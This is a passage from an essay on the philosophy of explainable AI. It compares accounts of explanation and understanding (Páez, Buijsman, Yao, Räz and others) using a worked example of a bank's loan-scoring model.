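Páez, a more hostile critic, denies in *Axe the X in XAI* that networks are explainable in any of the original four senses, and argues that the claim that they are explainable is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever caused the output, known or unknown, then every output has one and the claim is trivial. If an explanation is a true text about those causes, the claim is false, because nobody can always provide such a text.

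Erasmus and colleagues reject, as a basis for explainable AI, the *ontic* view held by some philosophers, on which explanations are physical things in the world and not descriptions of them. That view would make every network explainable as soon as it existed, which they say is not what people who call for explainable AI are asking for. Erasmus and colleagues mean explanations that scientists give, so their account does require true descriptions.

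Páez doubts that anyone could know that such a text is true. He says nobody can directly access a network's hidden layers or verify their weights. He cites a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which calls a model *identifiable* if enough training data could rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks often aren't identifiable. For example, an engineer can swap two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. Páez infers that nobody can tell which of the many equivalent models produced a given prediction.

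That inference is mistaken. Non-identifiability means that someone who had only the training data could not work out which weights the bank ended up with, but the bank has them in the file it loads whenever it scores an applicant. Anyone with the file can read the weights, repeat the arithmetic and check that the result is −0.5. Páez's objection does apply to the refused applicant, but only because the bank keeps the file secret.

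He also argues that even a reader who could see all the weights could not make sense of how they relate to income or debt, because each layer transforms its inputs in ways that depend on all the others. This is true of most large networks. But it supports Erasmus and colleagues' own claim that people can't understand the explanation.

Páez's objection about laws is stronger. Hempel held that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts is not a law. For example, "Every loan this branch made on Tuesday was under £5,000" summarises Tuesday's loans but does not explain them. Páez says that a description of a trained model is a list of this kind, since it consists of statements about individual weights. He adds that a trained model serves only the purpose it was built for.

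The weights alone are such a list, but together with the rules for combining them, they determine a score for every possible applicant, including people who will never apply. The summary of Tuesday's loans can't do that. Páez says much the same earlier in his chapter, where he calls models "akin to a law of nature" because they allow infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. He uses the comparison to argue that the four accounts can't explain whole models. It is difficult to hold that a model is too general to be explained as a particular fact and also too particular to explain anything.

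Páez's objection is partly right. Hempel wanted laws that mention no particular things, and the loan formula describes one bank's model, so it wouldn't count as a law of nature. But Erasmus and colleagues ask only for a "law-like proposition", and philosophers have no agreed definition of a law that would settle whether the formula is one. Either way, the loan refusal follows from a true general premise. Páez has shown that the derivation isn't quite what Hempel had in mind, but not that no explanation exists.

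He also says that a network given the same inputs may not make the same prediction. Yet one of his reasons for rejecting the statistical account is that a trained model does not behave stochastically. The second statement is right for an ordinary classifier with fixed weights, and Erasmus and colleagues need it for their deductions.

Páez has the stronger argument about the statistical account. Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain why the network is accurate in general, although Hempel designed it to explain individual events. They also don't say how details of a training procedure could be statistical laws. If the bank told the applicant that its model had learned from good data and was therefore probably right, she still wouldn't know how her debt affected the decision.

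Páez also objects that surrogates fail Erasmus and colleagues' own standard. They say that an interpretation produces another explanation, and that explanations have to be true. But a surrogate is not true of the model, so it can't be an explanation, and approximative interpretation would never produce what they say it does. The premise "the bank scores people by the surrogate's formula" is false, but they could replace it with one that states how large the error can be. Here, the new premise would be that the surrogate is off by at most 0.01 for anyone whose income and debt both lie within 0.1 of the applicant's. That is true, and since the surrogate gives her −0.5, her refusal follows from it. People would seldom have an exact limit to state for a real network, though, and without one Páez's objection stands.

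He is also right that the four accounts are of little help in explaining whole models. They explain single events, such as one refusal. The loan model's odd rule, that more debt raises the score once income is above 2, is a pattern across many scores, not a single event. Erasmus and colleagues allow an explanandum to contain many outputs at once, so they could try to explain the rule by explaining every score, but someone could derive every score without noticing the rule. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they had no solution to the problem of explaining general laws, and Páez thinks the situation is no better now.

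### Whether a network has causes in it

The other two accounts, the causal-mechanical and the new mechanist, require something physical. Páez objects that the signals between the nodes of a network are numbers, so talk of causes in a network is only an analogy. The computer chip does contain real causes, but nobody can match them to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers, and each run of the same program may use different physical parts.

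Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, agrees that these systems are not strictly causal. He treats a machine learning system as an abstract object, made of mathematics and software, that many computers can run. If the bank moved its loan model to a new server, applicants would get the same scores even though all the physical causes had changed. People who ask why the model refused someone want to know about the model, not the server, so the causal-mechanical account doesn't apply directly.

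Researchers who reverse-engineer networks describe their work in the terms that Páez rejects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are about the model itself, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They contrast ontic explanations with *epistemic* ones, which aim to make something understandable or predictable and may use idealisations that don't correspond to reality. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that networks contain representations and mechanisms that people can treat as implicit explanations of the networks' behaviour.

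This usage doesn't refute Páez, since researchers can call their findings causal by analogy. But the analogy holds in the respect that matters to them. If changing a value inside the bank's network changes the score, the score depends on that value, whether or not a philosopher would call the dependence causal.

Buijsman builds his alternative on this kind of dependence. His definition of explanation for XAI adapts the work of the philosopher James Woodward, for whom an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Under this definition, an explanation of an output needs a generalisation that relates inputs to outputs and gives approximately the right output for the actual input and for at least one other input that would have led to a different output. In his later chapter on mathematics, Buijsman keeps the dependence but drops the claim that it is causal.

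The definition sorts the bank's possible letters differently. "You would have been approved with a debt below 1" describes a different outcome but states no general relation between debt and score. Páez quotes Buijsman's view that such a statement helps only when it suggests "a reasonable generalization". The Shapley value of −2.25 for debt doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't show what the score would be if the debt were different. The surrogate qualifies because it gives the right score both for the applicant and for someone with the same income and a debt of 0.9, whom the bank would approve. Buijsman asks only for approximate truth, so he avoids the difficulty that surrogates create for Erasmus and colleagues.

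They had set Woodward's account aside because he wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they regard as irrelevant to whether something is an explanation. Páez finds their choice puzzling, since Woodward's account needs no physical mechanism. Their reason also looks weak because Buijsman's minimum conditions for an explanation don't mention satisfaction. The complete list of weights, with the rules for combining them, would meet those conditions because it gives the right score for everyone. So on this account, as on the other four, complexity doesn't stop something from being an explanation. Buijsman judges the quality of an explanation separately, by how accurate the generalisation is, how widely it applies and how abstract its variables are.

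Buijsman also distinguishes why a model gave an output from why it computes one function and not another. Some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because their training data consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces. More representative data reduced the gap. Explaining why the loan model rewards debt at high incomes would likewise require looking at the records it learned from, because the formula shows only that it does.

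The applicant's question is about the output. By Buijsman's definition, "at your income, your score is 1 minus your debt, and we approve scores above 0" would answer it even if she had no idea what a debt of 1.5 meant.

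## The view that understanding should be the goal

By Buijsman's definition, the bank can explain a refusal to an applicant who understands nothing of what it tells her. Páez starts with understanding instead in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). People explain models so that others will understand them, so he thinks researchers should first work out what it means to understand a model and then ask which methods help. In *Axe the X in XAI*, his later criticism of Erasmus and colleagues, he suggests "understandable AI" as a better name for the field.

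### Why Páez gives up on "explanation"

Páez thinks that explanations of opaque models can rarely be true in the way that philosophers of science usually require. Researchers nevertheless call a list of rules, a heat map or a similar past case an "explanation". Páez says that if anything that makes a model easier to understand counts as an explanation, the word no longer has a definite meaning.

He considers three responses: stipulating a definition, no longer requiring explanations to be true, or giving up the idea that "explanation" means one thing in machine learning. He calls the first unworkable and arbitrary, which is too hasty, since ISO/IEC stipulated a definition for use in one document. He chooses the third. On this view, rules, heat maps and past cases share only the aim of helping people understand, and it hardly matters whether anyone calls them explanations.

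His earlier paper gives two further reasons for the change. Students of a science can master the best explanations in their field, but doctors and parole officers aren't expected to become computer scientists, so different users will always need different things. Trust also depends on more than explanation. Two lenders with the same information about a model may reasonably disagree about whether to rely on it, because one has more to lose. This reason is weaker than the others, because the lenders could disagree just as easily if both understood the model perfectly.

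Páez also points out that people often come to understand things without an explanation in words. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, may see why a planet sometimes appears to move backwards, even if she couldn't explain it. A subway map distorts distances and the position of tunnels, but passengers can use it because it shows the right lines, stations and intersections.

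Conversely, someone can know the explanation of something without understanding it. A person may have heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but have no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. An applicant who learns that the bank refused her because of her debt may not know whether a higher income would have made up for it. Páez concludes that nobody can understand a decision without understanding something about the model that made it.

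### Understanding as an ability

Some philosophers, including Hempel, dismissed understanding as a subjective state that nobody could analyse rigorously. Páez answers them with accounts that treat understanding as an ability that other people can test. The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that someone understands a thing if she can correctly say what would have happened under different conditions and how to bring about a change she wants. Ylikoski adds that people judge each other's understanding by performance, not by guessing at mental states. Páez would also accept other kinds of success as evidence, such as repairing a system, profiting from it or gaming it.

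Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science, asks what makes a theory usable in this way. His criterion, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, is that a theory is *intelligible* to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations". This is a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it could still be intelligible.

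Suppose a loan officer notices that the score changes by x1 − 2 for each unit of debt. She can tell, without calculating anyone's score, that debt lowers the scores of people on average incomes, lowers scores less as income rises, and eventually raises them. The loan formula is therefore intelligible to her in de Regt's sense. A colleague who can only put in figures and work out the result has simulated the model in Lipton's sense, but may never notice this pattern.

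De Regt's criterion also helps with a difficulty for the ability view. An officer with a program that scores imaginary applicants could answer any what-if question by typing in the figures, and Ylikoski allows an ability to rest on any basis as long as the performance is correct. Páez doesn't want to count this as understanding. He says that tinkering with inputs supports only weak generalisations, and that real what-if reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. But he also says that tinkering can be a way to begin understanding a system. De Regt's criterion suggests that the officer is making progress towards understanding when she can predict roughly what the program will show before she runs it.

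Whether a theory meets the criterion depends on the people using it. De Regt and Dieks (2003) hold in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that the answer can change over time. In De Regt's example, which Páez quotes, the accepted view in the seventeenth century was that only a mechanics of bodies pushing each other was intelligible. After Newton's theory of gravitation succeeded, a force acting at a distance became the standard of intelligibility.

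This notion differs from the one in machine learning. Lou and colleagues judge intelligibility by the form of an equation. By their standard, an additive model with 500 curves is intelligible even if nobody can anticipate what it will do, while the loan formula is not, because it multiplies income by debt. For the loan officer, De Regt's standard could make the formula intelligible and the additive model unintelligible.

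The two notions also apply to different things. De Regt calls a theory intelligible when scientists can use it to understand something else, such as the planets. Lou and colleagues want the model that makes the predictions to be intelligible. If the bank explains its network with a surrogate, the surrogate corresponds to the theory and the network to the planets. The bank could then have a surrogate that is intelligible in de Regt's sense and still use a network that nobody can read.

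### Models that are "true enough"

A surrogate usually misdescribes the model it imitates, so Páez has to show that people can gain understanding from something false. He relies on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that science depends on useful falsehoods. In a passage Páez quotes, she says a model can be "true enough" because it is approximately true, because it is wrong only in irrelevant respects, or because it fails only in cases nobody cares about. A model that is true enough for one purpose may not be for another. Páez also follows Angela Potochnik, who thinks a representation often resembles its object in function. On this view, a surrogate is a tool, and someone who uses it correctly shows that she understands the original.

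Mittelstadt compared surrogates to scientific models to argue that surrogates aren't explanations in the ordinary sense. Páez accepts the comparison but counts it in favor of surrogates, because scientists learn a great deal from their models.

To see what success would mean, suppose the loan officer has only the local surrogate for the refused applicant, with weights of +2.5 for income and −1 for debt. If the applicant asks how far her debt would have to fall or her income rise, the officer can answer correctly. The surrogate is more than true enough for these questions, because it is exact when only one of the two figures changes.

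A customer with an income of 2.5 and a debt of 2 asks about her chances of approval. The surrogate predicts a score of 2.75 and the model gives 3.5, so the officer correctly expects an approval. The customer then asks whether reducing her debt to 1 would improve her score. The surrogate predicts a rise to 3.75, but the model's score falls to 3. The officer has predicted the decision correctly but given the wrong answer about what affects it. Testing the officer only on predicting decisions might not have revealed this error.

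She also can't tell from the surrogate itself where it stops being true enough. Páez recognises this problem, and requires surrogates to be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations". Truth therefore still matters, because the officer can safely use a false surrogate only if what the bank tells her about its limits is true.

Páez gives another reason for relaxing the demand for truth. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require what-if inferences to be correct, and Páez objects that people often can't check claims about what would have happened. This is a serious problem in climate science or history but a much smaller one for a trained model, because the bank can change the debt figure and run the model again. The objection applies again when the question is about the applicant's life. If she works fewer hours while moving to a cheaper house, her debt and her income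 may both change, and she can't learn from the model by how much.

Páez prefers surrogates that cover a whole model, such as small decision trees, to methods that give advice about single cases. Many of those methods change one input at a time and assume that the others stay fixed. They show how to change a result, but not why the change works. He also complains that such methods leave the black box unopened, and that relying on them is like trusting an oracle. But a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs doesn't provide the knowledge of the inner workings that he seems to want either. It can still offer a useful, broader view of the same inputs and outputs.

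His main example has a similar problem. It is a short list of if-then rules for estimating stroke risk, which Letham, Rudin and two others published in 2015. Doctors could use it as easily as an ordinary medical scoring system, and it did about as well as support vector machines. But its makers derived the rules from patient data, not from another model's outputs, so the list is an example of what Rudin recommends in place of surrogates.

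The evidence that rules produce understanding is also mixed. In a 2021 experiment that Páez cites, van der Waa and colleagues found that rules helped participants identify the decisive factor in a system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual examples helped with neither. Páez takes this as support for general rules, but predicting new cases was the more important test by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard.

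### Whether understanding requires a correct explanation

Other philosophers think that understanding requires explanation. Páez quotes Michael Strevens, who holds that explanation is "essentially involved in scientific understanding", and Kareem Khalifa, who says that philosophers can restate every worthwhile idea about scientific understanding as an idea about how people know explanations. If they are right, a loan officer understands a refusal only if she knows a correct explanation of it, and a field that abandoned explanation could not achieve understanding.

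Duncan Pritchard gives an example that favours those who think understanding requires truth. A man believes vandals burned down his house, but faulty wiring caused the fire. He clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but few people would say the engineer can't understand the collapse.

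The ability view is consistent with both verdicts. The homeowner would try to prevent another fire by buying better locks, which wouldn't work, while the engineer could design a bridge that stayed up. Khalifa and Strevens could accept the verdicts too, if they count a calculation that is accurate within known limits as a correct explanation. Both views also fit the case of the loan officer. If she knows that the surrogate is exact when only one figure changes, she knows something true about why a lower debt would have led to an approval. On the ability view, she understands because she can answer the question. Khalifa and Strevens could say that she can answer it because she knows a correct explanation.

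They would disagree in practice about how to check the bank's system. The bank could check whether its explanations were correct by comparing its letters with the model, but it would have to question the people who read the letters to find out whether anyone understood.

### The illusion of understanding

People are poor judges of whether they understand something. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that laypeople rated their own knowledge lower after they had to explain a phenomenon or device, or apply what they knew. Researchers have found this *illusion of explanatory depth* with bicycles, tides and political policies, among other subjects. One suspected cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together.

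Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who used AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional crowd-lending platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and the shading of each cell showed the Shapley value of that feature. The predictions came from a random forest that used seven features and had an accuracy of 0.83 on held-out data. Chromik and colleagues guided and observed 40 people through the study, then ran it without a moderator on 107 crowd workers. They expected the explanations to increase participants' sense of understanding, and expected that sense to weaken when participants examined it, which it did.

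A hard test can unsettle someone who understands quite well, so a drop in confidence doesn't directly measure how little people understood. But Shapley values do give people good reason to be less confident, because the values conceal how features interact. In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 scores 4. Her Shapley values are +4.5 for income and −0.5 for debt, so debt appears to count against her, as it did against the refused applicant. But one more unit of debt would raise her score to 5. The Shapley value for debt is negative for everyone with above-average debt and an income below 4. A lender could read a long table of these values, conclude that debt always lowers the score, and feel sure that she understood the model.

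Other studies suggest that explanations that feel easy carry a risk. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found feature importance and pictures of a model's decision boundary easier to understand than a description of its architecture. They understood what the easier explanations stated but did badly on questions about what those explanations did not specify. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, including wrong ones. This complicates Páez's position, since he recommends rules among other tools.

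Páez admits that surrogates can give "false assurances of comprehensibility". His best reply is that his goal was never the feeling of understanding. If understanding is an ability, a participant who feels sure but can't answer questions about new applicants doesn't understand the model, and researchers can find this out by asking her those questions. People can also gain the ability without the feeling. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one in which explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's performance without making them feel that they understood it better.

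This reply is convincing, but it makes Páez's proposal laborious to apply. He sets no general standard for how well someone must perform, because he thinks that depends on the person and the task, so researchers would need a new test for each use. Many don't test people at all. Páez cites a review of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included a user study.

### "Explanatory AI"

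Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, would move further from the model than Páez does. They say explainable AI mainly answers "How did the algorithm decide?", which is useful to developers and auditors. People who have to act on a recommendation more often need an answer to "Why does this make sense?" They propose "Explanatory AI" for systems that answer this second question, usually with a language model that can converse and adapt to its user. They want it to complement explainable AI, so a loan officer might keep a report on feature importance for the regulator and give the applicant a plain-language account.

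Meske and colleagues interviewed and observed six nursing staff in home care in Germany, and interviewed six AI experts from their own professional network. Their notes on a session with one nurse include the line "technical transparency is irrelevant when users don't understand the concepts behind it anyway", which is weak evidence of what nurses in general think. They also report that none of the nursing staff expressed a wish to understand how algorithms work. But the remarks they quote are mostly about paperwork, training and language barriers, and people seldom ask for information that they don't know they could use.

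Meske and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and comes from a single field of work. They haven't built a system of this kind or tested their mock-ups on users, and they say they have no evidence that Explanatory AI improves comprehension, decisions or safety. Some staff felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation", even without fully understanding the system's logic. Meske and colleagues cite this in favour of giving people less information at once, but it should worry them more than it does, because people with an illusion of understanding would also feel more confident.

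They do guard against explanations that merely sound plausible. An explanation may leave out details, but it must never give a reason that its source doesn't support. For a model's decision, that source is the model. The bank could leave out the formula and tell the refused applicant that her debt was too high for her income, but it couldn't tell her that people in her line of work often default, because the model doesn't use her occupation.

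A system could also explain the subject without referring to any model. An applicant might then learn why lenders worry about debt without understanding the model that refused her. The difference matters most where the model departs from good lending practice. If an applicant with an income of 3 asked why more debt would raise her score, the bank should tell her that the model does this and that nobody knows a good reason for it. A system designed to show why recommendations make sense might give her a reason anyway. One expert whom Meske and colleagues interviewed warned that generative AI might give "embellished answers" to accommodate the user.

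## The view that explanations should be sorted by the job they do

A pupil in a physics lesson who asks "Why is that car red?" wants to hear about wavelengths of light. A friend who knows that the car's owner usually avoids red may ask the same question and want to hear that the dealer had only red cars left. Both answers can be true, but neither would be much use to the other person. The example comes from *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, which concludes that a reason works as a practical explanation only if it suits the purpose of the question, helps the hearer to act in a more informed way and is at least roughly true.

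Several authors have drawn a similar lesson for AI. Like Páez, they accept that people use "explanation" for very different things, but they want to sort those things by purpose. The fullest proposal is Yao's *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021). Yao's *pluralism* is the view that there are several types of explanation, each with its own test of success, and that none makes the others unnecessary. Yao worries that a law requiring companies to explain their decisions could achieve little, because people would judge the explanations by the wrong test or by no clear test.

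### Two axes and four types

Yao classifies requests for explanation into four types along two axes. A request can be *mechanistic*, about the workings of the model, or *social*, about the people and institutions around it. It can also be about something *particular* or something *general*.

| Type | Position | What it should do | Methods that Yao lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Mechanistic, particular | Identify what in the model contributed to a particular output | Heat maps, LIME, Shapley values |
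| Expectation | Mechanistic, general | Identify regularities in the model's behaviour that people can count on | Interpretable models, robustness against adversarial attacks, removing bias from datasets |
| Explication | Social, particular | Make an output or an explanation understandable to the person who receives it | Interface design, "what-if" tools, a scale for measuring how well people understood |
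| Role | Social, general | Justify using the model in its social setting | Human review, plans for reducing risk, regulations |

Yao's example of an interpretable model is the neural additive model, in which a separate network computes each feature's curve. People can expect that no feature will change the effect of another. If the bank had used such a model, the effect of debt on the score could not have depended on income.

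Surveys usually sort methods by technique, such as whether they work on any model or only one kind, or by the form of their output. Yao sorts them by how people should evaluate them. LIME and a letter that reads "you would have been approved with a debt below 1" are technically similar, since both can explain a single case without access to the inside of the model. But LIME succeeds if it correctly identifies what affected the output, whereas the letter must also make sense to the applicant. Conversely, building a readable model and proving that small changes to an image cannot fool a classifier are very different techniques, but both let people know what to expect from a model.

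### What the types are based on

Yao uses Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if manipulating X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. An explanation therefore shows people where they could intervene, and each of Yao's types of explanation concerns a different place to do so. Someone would intervene on a particular trained model to change a particular output, and on the architecture to get broad guarantees. They would improve understanding by changing how they present the information. They might bring in human controllers or write new procedures if the model doesn't fit its social role.

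*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) sets out Woodward's conditions in more detail. An intervention on X must override whatever normally determines X, and it must affect Y only through X. Typing a new debt figure into the bank's software meets both conditions. Paying off the debt by taking a second job does not, because the job also raises the applicant's income, which affects her score separately.

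Woodward also prefers causal relationships that hold across a wide range of circumstances. "Each unit of debt changes the score by x1 − 2" is more stable than "each unit of debt lowers the score by 1" because it holds for every applicant, not only those with an income of 1.

Yao takes from the philosopher Carl Craver the idea that a mechanism has several levels, each with regularities that a description of the level below may not reveal. The movement of electrons in a processor makes a program run, but one can explain what the program does without describing the electrons. Craver also holds that a cause is relevant only if it makes the difference that the question is about. Suppose someone asks why a model classifies images as it does. If she is comparing parts of an image, the answer should identify which features mattered, but if she is comparing datasets, it should describe how the labels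 were distributed in each. The first answer would help her change the output for similar images, and the second would help her train a model that behaves differently.

The mechanistic-social axis extends the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels. The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, the *algorithmic* level is the procedure it uses, and the *implementational* level is the physical equipment that carries it out. In Yao's version for AI, these become the model's task, its architecture, and its settings and hardware. These three levels would be enough to describe a character in a computer game, but explainable AI is mainly concerned with models that affect people, so Yao adds a *social role*, the expectations that society attaches to whoever makes decisions like the model's. The other axis comes from Hempel's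 distinction between explaining particular facts and general regularities.

Yao uses a wrong prescription to show why both sides of the grid are needed. If a patient receives the wrong medicine, learning that the prescriber was a doctor doesn't show what went wrong. The doctor may have misjudged the case or used a faulty instrument. But finding out whether the prescriber was allowed to prescribe medicine at all requires asking about their qualification.

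### Four answers about one refusal

The applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.5 scored −0.5, and the bank refused her. Four people could ask for "an explanation" and each need a different answer.

An engineer checking the score wants a diagnostic explanation. Near this case, the score rises by 2.5 for each extra unit of income and falls by 1 for each extra unit of debt. The engineer can test this by changing each figure a little and running the model again. The applicant couldn't do much with these numbers unless she also knew her score, the cut-off and the size of a unit.

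She needs an explication telling her that an income just above 1.2, or a debt just below 1, would have meant approval. The bank should translate these figures into pounds, and could test the letter by asking her whether a debt of 1.2 would have been low enough. The engineer would learn little from the letter, because it would be the same if the bank scored people with the local surrogate instead of the formula. Both give exactly these two thresholds, although they treat many other applicants differently.

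An auditor wants to know what the model does in general, which calls for an expectation-explanation. For incomes above 2, more debt raises the score. The consequences are easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + (x1 − 2)·x2

When income is at least 2 and debt is at least average, the first term is positive and the second is never negative. The bank therefore approves all such applicants, however much they owe. This doesn't help the refused applicant, whose income is only 1. But the diagnostic answer, that debt lowers the score, would have misled the auditor, and the letter wouldn't have mentioned high incomes.

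Finally, a regulator may ask whether the bank is allowed to use this model and who reviews its decisions. This is a request for a role-explanation, and the answer might name the rules that permit automated scoring, the employee who can overturn a refusal and the procedure for complaints. The formula contains none of this information, and even a complete answer to the regulator wouldn't tell the applicant how much less she would have needed to owe to be approved.

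The four types still depend on one another. A letter that promised approval at a debt of 1.1 would be easy to understand but false, so the bank has to check its explications against the model. For this reason, Yao treats truth and understandability as separate tests. Engineers also need diagnostics even when they know a model's general behaviour, because the software might be reading income from the wrong column. A regulator who learned that the model approves people with any amount of debt would have good reason to stop the bank from using it.

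Yao recommends calling methods such as LIME "AI Model Diagnostics", so that people don't give them too much authority. Their output is like the data from a plane's flight recorder, which investigators use after a crash to find out what state the plane was in. That data is only part of the investigators' report, which also covers the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations, and recommends how to prevent another accident.

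### Difficulties with the grid

Several entries in Yao's grid, such as a human reviewer and a regulation, are safeguards or rules rather than explanations. Yao is sorting the changes that people can make to meet a demand, which follows from the emphasis on intervention but makes the word "explanation" misleading. If the bank appointed an excellent reviewer but never told the applicant, it would have done something about the model's role without explaining that role to her.

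"Particular" also changes meaning, referring to a particular output on the mechanistic side and to whether a particular person understands on the social side. The auditor's rule about high incomes is general, but the bank may still have to explain it to a loan officer who finds it baffling. Yao says that expectation-explanations must also be understandable to their audience. Explication therefore looks more like a further test that the other three types may have to pass than a separate type.

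The diagnostic type covers too much. Yao defines it by mechanisms within the model, but it includes LIME, which uses only inputs and outputs. LIME can find causes in Woodward's sense, because changing an input changes the output, but a mechanistic interpretability researcher would say that the mechanism was still missing. The type also includes Shapley values, which rank the refused applicant's features in the opposite order from LIME, so knowing that both methods are diagnostic doesn't help the engineer choose between them.

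On Yao's own account of relevance, an engineer can choose between the two methods by stating which comparison her question involves. The weights compare the applicant with people almost exactly like her, and the Shapley values compare her with the average applicant.

Stating an explanation's job also helps in choosing a method's settings. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues that LIME requires its user to define a neighbourhood around a case, but nobody has made explicit which aspect of the explanation this choice should control. The choice can change which feature gets the larger weight. The bank's surrogate gives income the larger weight when it is fitted close to the refused applicant. If the bank instead fits it to all its applicants, and income and debt vary independently, the weights are +1 for income and −2 for debt. The narrow neighbourhood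 suits someone who wants to know how this applicant's score would respond to small changes. The wide one suits someone who wants a rough summary of how the bank treats people, although it would give this applicant a debt weight of −2 instead of −0.5.

Yao says the taxonomy is neither complete nor the only one possible, and leaves it to others to develop measures for each type. That is a large omission, because the scheme defines its types by their tests. An auditor would know that an expectation-explanation has to describe the model's general behaviour, but not how many exceptions to that description are acceptable.

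### Dividing by audience

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, put more emphasis on the audience. They ask how someone will use an explanation, who will receive it and what that person already knows. They also ask what information the system can draw on to produce it, a question Yao's axes leave out. For example, a program that uses a decision tree has access to the rule at each branch, while a face recognition network has only the equations of its nodes.

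Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs. The passenger may need to know that it was trying to save a life. A court wants to know which rules led to the decision, so it can work out who is responsible for the damage. These questions fit Yao's types fairly well, although the court's is partly diagnostic and partly about roles.

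Gilpin's 2018 survey used two measures, interpretability and completeness. The 2022 paper has four: whether the audience can understand an explanation (*interpretability*), whether it is correct (*accuracy*), how deep it goes (*elaborateness*) and how well it describes the model (*faithfulness*). Gilpin and colleagues want every explanation to carry a "nutrition label" listing its purpose and scores. Separate scores can prevent some confusion between the quality of an explanation and the quality of the model. For example, a heat map showing that a cancer classifier relies on the hospital's name in the corner of the image is a good explanation of a bad model.

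They also suggest ideal scores for different audiences. Faithfulness should be high for developers and regulators, medium for users such as doctors, and low for the people a decision affects, because explanations for this last group are meant to build confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 survey's objection to winning trust by simplifying, or with their own warning about people trusting untrustworthy systems. They cite a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, who found that people are satisfied with "placebic" information, which has the form of an explanation but tells them nothing.

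The refused applicant would get the least faithful explanation, even though she might rearrange her finances because of it. She probably does want a short explanation, but "a debt below 1 would have been enough" is both short and exactly true. She needs an explanation that is less elaborate, but it doesn't have to be less faithful.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Zednik argues that the different questions Marr assigns to his three levels can show what knowledge different stakeholders need. An engineer repairing the loan model would presumably ask about its procedure, while an auditor might ask what it computes and why. Zednik includes people as the ones asking the questions, whereas Yao treats the social setting separately. Yao's addition helps when deciding whether the bank may use the model, since even a complete description of the model's task, procedure and hardware doesn't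 show who authorised its use.

### Dividing by what explains what

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, classifies explanations by two things: what someone wants to explain, and what they use to explain it. He divides machine learning into five parts, which are easy to identify in the loan example. *S* is the system in the world, here the borrowers and their repayments. *D* is the dataset, *F* is the function from inputs to outputs, *M* is the model that computes the function, and *O* is the optimisation procedure that trained the model. He then writes each type with the explanans on the left and the explanandum on the right:

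- M → ŷ explains a single output, ŷ, from the trained model, as a heat map does.
- {D′, F} → F explains the function's behaviour by feeding it new data, D′. This is possible for someone who can't see inside the model.
- {M, O} → F explains the function's behaviour from the model and its training.

If the thing to be explained is D or S, the researcher is using the model to understand the data or the world. A bank might do this to find out why people fail to repay loans.

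Räz uses these types to correct the claim that the people affected by decisions don't care about a model's inner workings. They may not want an explanation of M or O, but a good explanation of their result may still have to draw on both. For instance, if they ask why the model rewards debt at high incomes, their question is about F, but the answer may lie in the training.

The type alone doesn't determine exactly what someone is asking, so Räz also considers the contrast in the question. "Why did I get this result?" could be about the entire history of the decision. "Why was I refused rather than approved?" is about what separates refusals from approvals. "Which applications close to mine would have succeeded?" is narrower still, and the bank answers it in its letter.

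But narrow questions can leave out what most needs explaining. The letter takes the model as given and explains what would have had to be different about the applicant. She could also ask why the bank used this function rather than another. A model that scored people by x1 − 0.5·x2 would have given her 0.25 and approved her. Räz thinks people can reasonably ask for explanations of any part of the process, including why anyone is making such decisions at all. This is close to Yao's request for a role-explanation, but Räz reaches it by changing the contrast.

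Räz also questions Yao's claim that no type of explanation makes another unnecessary. He points out that a complete account of a function entails what would have happened with any other input, so anyone who could grasp the whole function wouldn't need separate counterfactuals. The loan formula entails the engineer's rates, the applicant's thresholds and the auditor's rule, but nobody could derive the rule about high incomes from the rates at one point. Yao's claim is therefore better supported for the social types than for the mechanistic ones, because someone could know everything the formula entails without making any of it clear to the applicant or showing that the bank may use it.

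If purposes decide what counts as an explanation, the idea could become trivial, because people might accept anything they liked. Räz replies that the person asking can choose the question but not the facts that answer it. For example, anyone who asks which similar applications would have succeeded needs to know where the model switches from refusal to approval, whatever their mood or background. He hopes that there is a limited number of reasonable requests, each with a limited number of acceptable answers. He admits that nobody has identified them yet, which also leaves open whether such lists could replace the disputed words.

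### Using goals to test explanations

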